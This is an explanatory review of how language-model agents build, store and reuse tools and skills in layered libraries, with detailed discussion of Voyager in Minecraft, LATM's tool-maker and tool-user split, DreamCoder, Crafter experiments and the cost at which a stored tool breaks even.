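# Tool-making and skill libraries among language-model agents: how reused tools build up in layers

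## How agents come to build on stored tools and skills

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which an agent writes a piece of code or a page of instructions, the surrounding program saves it, and the same agent or a different one uses it on a later task. In LATM, one model makes a tool and another uses it. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves skills that call its earlier skills. Stored items that rely on other stored items form layers, which can grow without anyone planning the whole.

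Agents need a store because they otherwise lose what they worked out on earlier tasks. An agent works in episodes, each a single run on one task, and at the end of an episode the system clears the working context, the text that the model can read. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the research on agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed a hundred null-pointer errors and starts on the next one with no benefit from the earlier fixes.

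Storing a procedure can save tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) when similar tasks recur. Suppose, for illustration, that working out a procedure takes 20,000 tokens, writing it up and checking it takes another 10,000, and finding and reading it later takes 2,000. Over ten similar tasks, an agent with a store uses 48,000 tokens and an agent without one uses 200,000. If no similar task follows the first, the 10,000 tokens used to write up and check the procedure are wasted. Jiang and colleagues also expect stored procedures to be more reliable, since a procedure that has worked in several contexts is safer than a plan made up on the spot. That holds only if somebody checked the procedure, because an agent that saves a wrong one can easily repeat the mistake.

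### Tools, skills and libraries

A tool is code with a fixed interface that an agent can call, such as a web search or a function that writes a file. A skill is a stored, reusable procedure, in code or written instructions, with some indication of when to use it. Many skills are skill files, which are text that the agent reads at run time, sometimes packaged with scripts. A skill library stores tools or skills that an agent retrieves for new tasks.

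The boundary between tools and skills is less settled. Jiang and colleagues treat a tool as a single operation with no decisions inside it, while a skill may call several tools and specifies an order and a stopping point. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an operation from the know-how for using it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, classifies an item by its history, so the same Python function is a tool if an outsider supplied it and a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it and maintains it. The choice of definition matters little for layering, because an item that calls another depends on it under either name.

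Jiang and colleagues also define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R). A skill for making planks in a Minecraft-like game can illustrate the parts.

- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent observes and what its goal is, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. Here it returns 1 when the agent holds logs and needs planks.
- π is the policy, the procedure itself. It takes the current observation and the history of the run, and gives the next step. It may be code, written instructions, a trained controller or a mixture.
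- T is the termination condition. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or not: the planks are ready, or the logs have run out.
- R is the reusable interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and what comes back. Another program can ask for eight planks without any knowledge of how the skill makes them.

A skill needs all four parts. C marks the situations the skill suits, π is the procedure, T marks when a caller can resume its own work, and R lets other programs invoke the skill. C, π and T have counterparts in the "options" of reinforcement learning, which are stretches of behaviour with a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition. The added part, R, lets one skill call another by name.

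Layering comes from a skill's policy, which Jiang and colleagues write as π: O × H → A ∪ Σ, where O is the set of observations, H the history, A the set of basic actions and Σ the skill library. The next step can therefore be a basic action or a whole stored skill, whose own policy may pick another skill.

Li finds this definition adequate for a fixed library, but a changing library also needs a record of versions, edits, checks and descent, and some way to describe the library as a whole. Zhou and colleagues instead define a skill as an instruction document, its supporting resources and its conditions of use. Their definition suits skill files, which often have no formal inputs or outputs. It also covers a looser kind of link, in which one skill file includes an instruction, written as an ordinary sentence, to follow another file first. This creates a dependency just as a function call does,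 but a program that scans the library will find it less reliably.

### From writing to revising

Surveys divide the life cycle of a skill into four, seven or eight stages. The basic steps are writing, checking, storing, retrieving, calling and revising the skill.

Writing a tool or skill usually starts from a successful run. The agent, or a second prompt to the same model, turns the record of that run into a procedure. The hard part is generalization, because a log of how the agent made four planks beside one particular tree has to become a procedure for making any number of planks from any tree. Models easily produce plausible candidates, so much depends on the check that follows, which may be a unit test, a trial run in the environment or another model's judgment. If a system admits every candidate, its collection only grows. Li treats the line between candidates and admitted items as the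 most important boundary in the cycle.

The program then stores the item with a description, and perhaps its version history and links to other items. To retrieve it, many systems turn the new task and every description into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and load the few closest matches. Others show the agent short descriptions and load an item's full text only when the agent picks it. Both methods work less well as the library grows. In the experiments that Li reviews, search over a flat list can get worse somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills, because each new item adds more distraction than help.

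When skills build on other skills, a search can find one skill but miss those it depends on. A search for "mine iron" may find the skill for mining iron, but is unlikely to return the skill for gathering wood. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) uses a program that maps in advance which skills need which, then at run time follows those links back from a matching skill to its prerequisites. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks for agents with skills, average reward was 7.0 points higher than when the entire library was loaded, and token use was 56.7% lower. Following the links forwards instead lowered reward by 9.1 points, a bigger loss than removing the map. In a comparison with equal context budgets, the rate at which the search returned both members of a dependent pair fell from 0.654 to 0.362. So it matters that an agent receives a skill's prerequisites along with the skill itself,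 at least when the library holds skills that depend on one another.

How an agent uses a stored skill depends on the skill's form. Code does the same thing each time it gets the same inputs, whereas the model reads written instructions in its context and interprets them anew each time. Both kinds can become outdated when their environment changes, which is one reason agents and maintainers revise them. They also merge duplicates, split long skills and delete useless ones.

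Layers also cause trouble when an agent revises a skill. For example, an agent might edit the plank skill so that its input counts logs instead of planks. The plank skill would pass its own test, but the table skill would still call it with an input of four. It would then use four logs when one is enough, or stop because the agent has only one. Jiang and colleagues recommend two practices from ordinary software development, keeping an audited map of dependencies and tying each user of a skill to a fixed version. PSN, a system in Li's survey, treats structural edits as provisional and reverts them if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. That rule would catch the faulty plank edit only if one of the three tasks needed a table.

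### Three tests of layering

A library can hold thousands of items without having layers. Anyone who calls a library layered should be able to show three things.

1. Reuse: agents use stored items on tasks other than the ones for which they were written.
2. Building: stored items call or build on other stored items.
3. Removal: if somebody takes an item away, whatever rests on it fails or does worse.

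A library of five skills illustrates the counting. Skill A gathers wood. B makes planks and calls A. C makes a table and calls B. D makes a pickaxe and calls B and C. E mines iron and calls D.

| Skill | Calls | Direct callers | Items that rest on it | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gathers wood | none | 1 (B) | 4 (B, C, D, E) | 1 |
| B, makes planks | A | 2 (C, D) | 3 (C, D, E) | 2 |
| C, makes a table | B | 1 (D) | 2 (D, E) | 3 |
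| D, makes a pickaxe | B, C | 1 (E) | 1 (E) | 4 |
| E, mines iron | D | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Counting direct callers would misidentify the foundation of this library. B has the most direct callers, with two, but the other four skills all depend on A, directly or indirectly, even though A has only one direct caller. The library's depth is five, counted along the longest path, from E through D, C and B to A.

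Usage logs mislead in a different way, because a single task can use the same skill several times. If each skill makes each of its calls once, one run of E runs B twice, once directly from D and once through C, and so runs A twice as well. The log then shows two uses of A, the wood skill, in an episode whose only task was to mine iron. A thousand such episodes would add two thousand uses of A, all from one kind of task. A count of calls is therefore evidence of reuse only alongside a count of the different tasks that led to them.

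The table is enough to answer the building test, but it gives only a prediction for the removal test. According to the table, deleting A would stop four skills from working. In practice, the agent may notice the error, gather wood with basic actions and write a new version of A, losing only some tokens and time. The loss could also be larger than the table suggests if a skill file elsewhere has a written instruction to gather wood first. Measuring the loss requires running the same tasks with and without A. The *Graph-of-Skills* comparisons come close to this, since worse retrieval leaves the agent without prerequisites, but they change the whole selection of skills at once and so cannot measure the effect of any single skill.

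Agents can reuse a stored tool often without building on it. For example, they may use a date-formatting function on hundreds of tasks while no other stored item ever calls it. They could also build many layers of skills that no later task needs.

### What designers fix and what they leave open

Designers build the store, write the retrieval rule and the prompt for saving skills, and usually choose the check. In most of these systems, they do not choose which items the agent writes or which of those items the others build on. These outcomes can be called emergent, although the design limits what can emerge.

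*SkillCraft* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that turn sequences of tool calls into skills. In its standard mode, a skill can call basic tools but not other skills, so agents cannot build a second layer of skills. A hierarchical mode allows skills to call other skills, nested up to ten deep. A flat library is therefore evidence of how agents choose to build only if it comes from the hierarchical mode.

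The environment also affects the outcome. In the five-skill example, the game's recipes require wood before planks and planks before a table, so the agent could not choose the order of the actions, but it could choose how to structure the code. If it had written one long function that did everything from the first log to the iron, the library would have had one item and one layer. We can credit agents with a structure only after separating the steps that the task required from the calls that the agents chose to write.

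If a retrieval rule ranks items with many past uses higher, an early skill can become a foundation for later ones mostly because the search kept returning it. Running the same design several times shows whether the same skills become foundations each time. If they do, the tasks, the retrieval rule or the underlying model's tendencies are probably the reason. If the foundations differ between runs, the designers cannot have fixed them in advance.

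### Library learning and the cultural ratchet

Programs that build their own libraries are older than language-model agents. In program synthesis, a system searches for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. The best-known example that builds a library is probably *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which works in cycles. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then rewrites the solutions into equivalent forms, looks for parts they share, and adds those parts to the library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network on past solutions and on random programs drawn from the library, to guide the next search.

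The designers' main lever is the goal of the rewriting step. The system looks for the library L that makes this total as small as possible:

length of L + sum of the lengths of the solutions, rewritten with L

Each new function makes the library larger, so the system keeps one only if it shortens the solutions by more than it adds to the library. Nobody tells the system which functions to find. On list-processing tasks, it learned a function that filters a list, used that to build one that finds the maximum, used the maximum function to build one that finds the nth largest element, and used that to sort. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find the 32-call version.

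Ellis and colleagues' system clearly meets the reuse and building tests. The evidence on removal is strong but coarse, because they switched off the learning of new functions altogether rather than deleting functions one at a time. In two domains, drawing pictures and building block towers, the full system solved nearly all of the held-out tasks, while none of the alternative systems solved more than 60%. The full system also did better than versions that saved whole solutions without searching for shared parts. Deeper libraries went with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79), but the trained network both produced deeper libraries and improved results at any given depth, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of depth. Language-model agents are mostly just prompted to save what looks useful, without a goal that penalizes saving items no later task needs.

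The other old idea comes from the study of human culture. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, describe a "ratchet effect", in which people copy a practice fairly faithfully, somebody modifies it, and the modified version stays in place until somebody modifies it again. Faithful copying stops the group from slipping back. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, gives the usual example of the ratchet failing in Tasmania, where changes in population are thought to have led people to lose some of their complex tools. Computers copy files exactly, so a skill library is unlikely to garble a skill, but it can effectively lose one when the search stops returning it or when the software the skill relies on changes.

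One experiment put human players in a situation close to that of an agent that forgets. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight and had each person play ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game. After playing, each person could edit the message from the previous player and pass it on. First-generation players completed almost 20 levels on average across the ten games, and each later generation added about one and a half. Progress on each game looked much like that of people who played alone with unlimited lives. When a player did badly, the message often survived, and the next player could recover. Knowledge can accumulate in this way for a long time without forming layers. The message went through successive versions, as a single skill can, but it had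 no parts that called one another.

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009) argue in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* that chimpanzee traditions stay within a "zone of latent solutions", behaviour already within the species' cognitive repertoire, while human culture accumulates modifications over time. A similar distinction applies to deleting stored skills. If the model can write the plank function again at the first attempt, replacing the deleted copy takes a few hundred tokens. If the function took many failed episodes to get right, deleting it may leave every skill that depends on it unusable for about as long as it took to develop.

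## Voyager: Minecraft skills that call earlier skills

The plank skill in the earlier examples has a real counterpart in Voyager, which wrote a function for making planks and saved it for later tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built the agent on GPT-4 and let it choose its own tasks. They never changed the model's weights, so anything Voyager learned had to be in its library or its list of past tasks.

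Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them mine better materials for the next tools. Layered skills are useful in such a game but hard to interpret, because the layers may simply copy the game's recipes.

### From a proposed task to a stored skill

Voyager reads a text description of its inventory and surroundings rather than seeing the screen, and it acts by running JavaScript. Wang and colleagues gave it a set of basic functions built on Mineflayer, an existing programming interface for Minecraft. One of these, mineBlock, makes the character find blocks of one kind within 32 blocks, walk to them and collect them. Others craft items, smelt ore and kill animals. A stored skill is a longer function that calls these basic functions and sometimes other stored skills.

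Each new skill comes out of the following loop.

1. GPT-4 proposes one task, such as mining three logs. Its prompt contains the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, the agent's current state, and the tasks it has completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this part the automatic curriculum.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes general advice on the task. The program adds feedback from the game, turns the text into an embedding and retrieves the five skills with the closest descriptions.
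3. GPT-4 reads those skills and the basic functions, then writes a new function for the task.
4. The program runs the function. The game returns messages, for instance that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks, and the JavaScript interpreter returns any errors.
5. A second call to GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the agent's state and decides whether the agent succeeded. If not, the critic writes advice and GPT-4 revises the function, for up to four rounds in total.
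6. If the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5 describes the function in a few sentences and the program stores the code under an embedding of that description. Otherwise the program adds the task to the failed list, and the curriculum can propose it again later.

In a test with 309 samples, the search returned the right skill among its first five results 96.5% of the time. But this only measures which skills GPT-4 was shown, and GPT-4 could still write everything from scratch.

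The check in step 5 can accept a faulty skill. For a mining task, the critic needs only the final inventory, and its prompt does not include what the agent held before. If the first version of a function for mining three logs collects two and then crashes, the revised version has to find only one more. The critic accepts it because the inventory now holds three logs, and the library gains a skill that has never mined three logs in one run. Wang and colleagues also report plain mistakes, such as the critic failing to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Still, the agent found 73% fewer kinds of item without the critic. Jiang and colleagues likewise link Voyager's success with self-written skills to automatic checking in a constrained environment.

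In their prompt to GPT-4, Wang and colleagues asked for generic functions and wrote, "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." Another rule in the prompt limits this reuse by requiring every function to take the game character as its only argument, so a caller cannot change the number of blocks a mining skill collects from ten to eight. Because the curriculum proposes tasks with specific quantities, the agent easily ends up with a separate skill for each quantity. A project page, *minecraft gameplay and voyager seed skills* (2026), lists both mineTenCobblestone and mineEightCobblestone in Voyager's released library.

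### Following a skill down to the skills below it

The appendix to the 2023 paper prints five stored skills in full, three of which call a non-basic function. The best example is probably catchFiveFishSafely.

This function first checks the inventory for a fishing rod and, if there is none, calls a separate skill, craftFishingRod. The character then explores until it finds water, walks to the edge and fishes five times, repeating any attempt that the game cancels. In Minecraft, a fishing rod requires sticks, sticks require planks and planks require logs. To get the sticks, craftFishingRod may use craftWoodenPlanks, which calls mineWoodLog when the agent has no logs, or it may do everything with the basic functions. Wang and colleagues do not print the code for craftFishingRod, so we can confirm that the fishing function calls craftFishingRod and that craftWoodenPlanks calls mineWoodLog, but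 not whether these calls form one chain.

The printed version of craftWoodenPlanks also has a bug in the part that calls mineWoodLog. The function checks which type of log the agent holds and stores the result. If the agent has no log, the function calls mineWoodLog but doesn't check again, so it has no log type to match to planks and tries to craft an item with no name. A second attempt would work, because by then the agent has a log. The critic could easily have missed the bug, since it needs only one success and the agent may already have been carrying logs. A stored skill can therefore contain a call to an earlier skill even if that call has never worked properly.

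Each of the three printed calls runs only when the agent lacks a particular item: a rod, a log or a furnace. An agent with a well-stocked inventory could run the fishing skill a hundred times without using the earlier skill it builds on. Voyager also kept its inventory when its character died, which made such shortages rarer. Counting the calls written in the code, rather than the calls that actually ran, will therefore give a higher figure for how much skills build on earlier ones.

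### What the library added in the 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing agent designs. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. None was made for Minecraft, so the team adapted them. Each agent had three runs of 160 prompting iterations, and the model wrote or revised code once in each iteration.

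Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. In the journal version of the paper, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give the ratio as 3.1. AutoGPT, the strongest of the three, collected 11, 22 and 25 items in its runs. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far, and reached its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each level of tool.

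| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager's famous 15.3-fold speedup over AutoGPT in making a wooden tool has very little to do with the skill library. Without the library, Voyager still made a wooden tool about 13 times faster than AutoGPT, and it reached stone tools slightly sooner than the full system did. This makes sense because a new agent has almost nothing in its library. The library helps later, with iron tools and one diamond tool, but three runs per agent are too few to be sure how much. The stronger evidence for the library is that Voyager without it tended to stop finding new items later in its runs.

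Wang and colleagues say this is because the library encourages new skills to build on older ones. That may be right, but their ablation (a test with one component switched off) cannot show it, because removing the library took away both functions that GPT-4 could call and five worked examples of Minecraft code that it could imitate. A better test would show GPT-4 the stored skills but forbid it from calling them. If the agent still kept finding new items, the library's benefit came mostly from the examples.

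The curriculum mattered even more than the critic. When tasks came in random order, the agent discovered 93% fewer items because it kept facing tasks it was not ready for.

To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, the team then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table below shows the average number of iterations needed, with successes out of three in brackets. ReAct and Reflexion again solved none of the tasks.

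| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) | none (0) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none (0) | 30 (2) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |

This is good evidence of reuse, the first of the three tests of layering. The stored skills cut the number of iterations needed by about a fifth to a half. But GPT-4 and the rest of the loop could solve nearly all of these tasks without them, only more slowly. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without its library and in all 12 with it.

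AutoGPT went from no successes to four in 12 attempts when it had Voyager's library. A skill library can therefore help an agent that did not write it, although both agents used GPT-4, and a different model might have had more trouble with the code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for the physical world, concludes that a library can remain useful after the agent that built it is no longer used. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, includes some of Voyager's skills in its library of 40 basic and 183 composite skills. Odyssey's developers wrote that library and chose which of Voyager's skills to keep, so it is little evidence of what agents build on their own.

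### How much of the structure came from Minecraft

A sceptic could say that Voyager discovered no hierarchy. Minecraft's recipes fix the order of the stages, and any agent that makes a diamond tool has to go through them. The milestones in the first table therefore measure how quickly an agent completes a sequence set by the game's designers.

Voyager also started with GPT-4's existing knowledge of Minecraft's tech tree. Wang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 consult a Minecraft wiki to answer questions about the game, but they describe the wiki as optional because the model already had a good understanding of the game. Existing knowledge also let the curriculum propose tasks in a sensible order. Voyager mostly did not have to discover which steps to take, but it still had to learn how to carry them out in code.

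As in the five-skill example, though, the agent could choose how to structure the code. A function for making a shovel can call a stored plank skill or make the planks itself. Wang and colleagues show a draft function for a stone shovel in which GPT-4 did the latter. If the agent is short of sticks and planks, the function uses only basic functions to mine a log, craft planks and craft sticks. For the same game with the same recipes, GPT-4 also wrote the plank skill, which calls an earlier skill, mineWoodLog.

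However, the prompt included an instruction to reuse the available programs as much as possible, so GPT-4 did not make these calls entirely unprompted. The agent still decided which skills to write, where one ended and the next began, and which earlier ones to call. To judge how much structure resulted, we would need to know how many stored skills call others, how long the chains are, and whether the same skills end up at the bottom in different runs. Wang and colleagues report none of these. They give examples of skills that call earlier ones, and their only removal test takes away the whole library.

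An experiment with altered recipes could separate the game's influence from the model's prior knowledge. If planks required stone, an agent that learned from the game would reorganise its skills around stone, while one that relied on its training would probably keep writing skills in the familiar order and failing.

### Counting the calls in Crafter

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, did count the calls. They ran an adapted Voyager with GPT-5.4-mini in Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent tries to unlock 22 achievements, such as placing a table or making an iron pickaxe. In each of three runs, it played 200 episodes and could add skills but never edit them. It finished with an average of 1,077 functions per run.

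The longest chain of calls averaged 5.7, so the agent did build in layers. But the average depth across all functions was only 0.44, where a depth of zero means that a function calls no other stored function. More than half of the functions must therefore have had a depth of zero, and only a few were built on long chains of calls. Researchers have also found low reuse in mathematics.

Huang and colleagues also measured density, which compares the links in a library with all the links it could have:

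density = E / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of functions and E is the number of links from one function to another that it calls. Voyager's density was 0.0005, while the team's own system, SpeedRunner, reached 0.149 with 22 functions. This roughly 300-fold ratio exaggerates the difference, because the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the library's size. Multiplying the density by n − 1 gives the average number of other functions that each function calls. By this rough calculation, a Voyager function called about 0.5 others and a SpeedRunner function about 3, a sixfold difference.

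The two systems differ most in how they treat old skills. After every ten episodes, SpeedRunner has a coding agent search the records of past play and then add, rewrite or delete functions, whereas Voyager can only add them. One of Voyager's libraries contained 212 nearly identical functions for collecting a single log, and the same 14 lines for reading the game's description appeared in every function. When Huang and colleagues doubled the number of zombies, Voyager wrote new functions for new encounters, including one for collecting a log while avoiding a zombie to the east. SpeedRunner added a combat option to functions it already had, so every skill that called them could use it. Jiang and colleagues use the term "skill debt" for the clutter that builds up in a library without good checks or human oversight, by analogy with the technical debt of badly maintained software.

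Both agents played the same game with the same model and the same crafting order, but ended up with very different libraries. The game's hierarchy cannot explain that difference, so the rules for saving and editing skills must have had a large effect.

Voyager's large library did not improve its play either. Huang and colleagues took the final library of 909 skills from one run and tested the agent on 30 new worlds, showing it only the most recent skills.

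| Skills shown to the agent | Achievements unlocked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3% |
| 50 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 12.9% |
| 200 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 17.4% |
| 800 | 12.7% |
| 909 (all) | 15.3% |

The agent did no better with a shorter list of skills than with none, so the problem was not simply that the library had grown too long to read. This agent did no worse without the entire library. Hidden skills still worked when a visible one called them, so the test does not show what would happen if the lower layers were deleted.

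Voyager faced harder conditions in these tests than in 2023, so the results do not overturn the earlier ones. In Minecraft, the agent kept its belongings after death and could retry a task in the same world, whereas in Crafter it had to start again in a new world with nothing. During the tests it was also given the whole library at once, while the original retrieved five skills at a time. Crafter's basic actions move the character only one step, so every skill had to handle the walking that mineBlock does automatically in Minecraft. The original library might have scored better on the same measures, but it shares the design that produced the duplicates and was already accumulating functions without a quantity setting.

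### Later skill libraries in Minecraft

Other developers have kept Voyager's skill library and changed the rest of the system. *VoyagerVision* (2025), for example, adds image input, which makes it possible to learn placing and building skills. Voyager could hardly learn these because its curriculum avoided most such tasks, which its critic could not check from text.

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) introduces PSN and tests it against Voyager in Minecraft and Crafter. The paper describes Voyager's library as flat. That is accurate for how the skills are stored, as a list of functions searched by similarity, although some of the functions call one another. PSN keeps its skills as a network, uses records of each run to identify which skill caused a failure, and reorganises skills that overlap. It reverts a structural edit when success falls.

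*EvolvingBrain* (2026) organizes skills into levels chosen by its designers. Its agents can start with a general skill for a domain, then move down to plans and individual actions. The experiments compare each model with and without stored skills, and include a set of Minecraft tasks called VAB-Minecraft. The table shows success rates for the version with domain, plan and action skills, averaged over three runs.

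| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 75.3% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 74.6% | 5.8 |

Stored skills still helped in 2026, but they helped the weakest of the three models, Qwen3.8-27B, the most. This could be partly because the other two had less room to improve, so the share of failures that the skills removed is a fairer comparison. The skills removed 31% of Qwen3.8-27B's failures and between 18% and 19% of the other two models' failures. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the 2023 transfer test, in which GPT-4 could already do most of the tasks and the library mainly saved it time.

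## LATM: one model makes the tool, another uses it

AutoGPT solved more tasks with Voyager's library than without it, but both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test could not show whether a weaker model can use what a stronger one has written. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a weaker model use tools written by a stronger one. In their system, LATM, an expensive model (the tool maker) writes a Python function for one type of problem, and a cheaper model (the tool user) calls the function whenever a problem of that type comes up. In the main experiments, GPT-4 was the maker and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the user. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

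### From six solved examples to a finished tool

The maker starts with six solved examples of a task, using three to write the tool and three to test it. One of the tasks, Logical Deduction, consists of puzzles about the order of five objects. In one puzzle, a shelf holds a white, a green, a brown, a gray and an orange book. The gray book is to the right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is right of the white one and left of the orange one. The question is which book is third from the left.

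1. Proposing: the maker reads three solved puzzles and writes a general function. GPT-4 wrote find_order, which takes a list of objects and a list of constraints, goes through the possible orderings (120 for five objects) and returns the first one that satisfies every constraint. If the code crashes, the maker reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.
2. Verification: the maker turns each of the other three puzzles into a call to the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, the maker can rewrite the call but not the function.
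3. Wrapping: the maker packages the function with the worked calls from the tests. In the call for the bookshelf, each sentence of the puzzle becomes a line of code. "Second from the right", for instance, becomes a condition that the green book's position equals the length of the list minus two.
4. Use: the user model reads the package and a new puzzle, then writes a similar call in a single attempt. The program runs it and converts the result into an answer.

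The user model only translates the English puzzle into constraints, and the function searches for the solution. For the bookshelf, the search returns white, brown, orange, green, gray, so the answer is orange.

The verification step mainly provides worked examples of how to call the tool, and it rarely leads to repairs. In 60 trials, Cai and colleagues saw only two in which the tool maker used an error message to correct a mistake.

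When different types of problems arrive in one stream, a third model, the dispatcher, reads short descriptions of the stored functions and either names one that fits or reports that none does. If one fits, the user model gets the problem and the tool. Otherwise a powerful model or a person solves the problem, and the system saves such problems until it has enough for the maker to write a new tool. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as dispatcher, the system picked the right tool for 95% of problems. In a second test, where two of the four tasks had no tool yet, it correctly chose between using a stored tool and requesting a new one 96% of the time. These were easy choices among a handful of very different tasks, and search in large skill libraries is much less reliable.

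### What the tools did for each model

Cai and colleagues used six tasks with 240 test problems each. Apart from Logical Deduction, the tasks were tracking objects through a series of swaps, closing open brackets in the right order (Dyck Language), sorting words, finding a number from its remainders (the Chinese Remainder Theorem) and finding the earliest meeting time that suits two people. The table shows the share of correct answers.

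| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-4 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 with its own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 66.4% | 88.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Tracking objects | 61.6% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Closing brackets | 20.4% | 63.6% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Remainders | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Meetings | 18.9% | 55.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
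| Average | 37.8% | 66.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

With the tools, the cheap model was almost as accurate as the expensive model using the same tools, and far more accurate than the expensive model working alone. But the models working alone had to answer in text and could not run code. On the remainder and meeting problems, they also answered without writing out their reasoning first. One of the remainder problems asks for a number of up to about 1.2 million that leaves three given remainders, which a short program can find easily but a model is very unlikely to find without one. Much of the gain therefore comes from being able to run code, regardless of who wrote it.

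A test of GPT-3.5 as the maker helps to separate the two effects. In five attempts per task, all of its tools passed verification for brackets, sorting and remainders, and none passed for the other three tasks. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four attempts out of five on those harder tasks. GPT-3.5 usually failed because its function worked only on the examples it had seen. So only half of the tasks needed the stronger maker. The user could probably have made its own tools for the rest, including remainders, where the gain was largest.

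A model can also be too weak to use a good tool well. When Cai and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 tools to davinci, an older model, it solved 11.6% of the Logical Deduction puzzles, less than it would have by guessing among the five options. Ada, the smallest model they tried, solved 66% of the remainder problems, where the call mostly copies numbers from the question, but none of the meeting problems. GPT-3.5 solved only 36.8% of the Logical Deduction puzzles when given GPT-4's written reasoning instead of its code. Even GPT-4 occasionally misused the tool for the bracket task by closing some of the brackets itself before passing the text to the function, which then returned a wrong answer.

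LATM's library has only one layer. Each tool serves one type of problem, and the prompt tells the maker to use only standard Python libraries, so tools do not call one another. Reuse is frequent but narrow, since all 240 problems in a task have the same form. GPT-3.5 still depends heavily on the tools, and its average accuracy falls from 95.0% to 37.8% without them. Cai and colleagues, not the models, decided which model would make tools, which would use them and which would dispatch, whereas in some later experiments agents choose for themselves whether to search for a solution or copy one.

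### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose that making a tool costs M, that solving one problem directly costs d, and that solving it with the tool costs u. For n problems the costs are:

without the tool: nd

with the tool: M + nu

The tool is cheaper once M + nu < nd. If u < d, this means n > M / (d − u), because each use saves d − u and the total savings must exceed M, the cost of making the tool. If M = 60, d = 4 and u = 1, each use saves 3, so the tool breaks even after 60 / 3 = 20 uses, when both methods have cost 80. After 100 uses, the direct method has cost 400 and the tool 160. If u is at least as large as d, the tool never breaks even.

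Cai and colleagues give the cost of solving n problems only roughly, as nC for GPT-4 alone and nc + C for GPT-3.5 with a tool, where C and c are the prices of one call to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. If c is 1, C is 15 and making a tool takes ten calls to GPT-4, the tool costs 150 to make. It then saves 14 per problem compared with GPT-4 alone and breaks even on the eleventh problem, assuming all calls are equally long. LATM saves money by having a cheaper model do work that GPT-4 would otherwise do, so the tool saves nothing compared with GPT-3.5 alone, or when GPT-4 uses it itself. In both cases, each problem still takes one call to the same model.

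In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when one model played both roles. GPT-5.4 mini wrote skills for 12 tasks and then used them in fresh attempts at the same tasks. The skills never broke even in tokens or money, since attempts with a skill used no fewer tokens and cost no less than attempts without one. They did save time, and would have made up for the time spent writing them after 14 uses if the model wrote the skill beforehand, or 9 if it wrote the skill after a first attempt.

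A more favourable case is repetitive work for which a model would otherwise reason at length. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, arrive at the same formula in *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026). They replaced a model that writes database queries with a set of stored query templates and a short model call that picks one and fills it in. Each template took 7,691 tokens to make and 888 tokens per use. Kimi K2 Thinking needed 1,998 tokens to answer the same request directly, so a template broke even after 7 uses. Claude Sonnet 5 needed only 1,032, so a template broke even after about 53. A model that already solves a problem in few tokens saves less by using a tool, even a perfect one.

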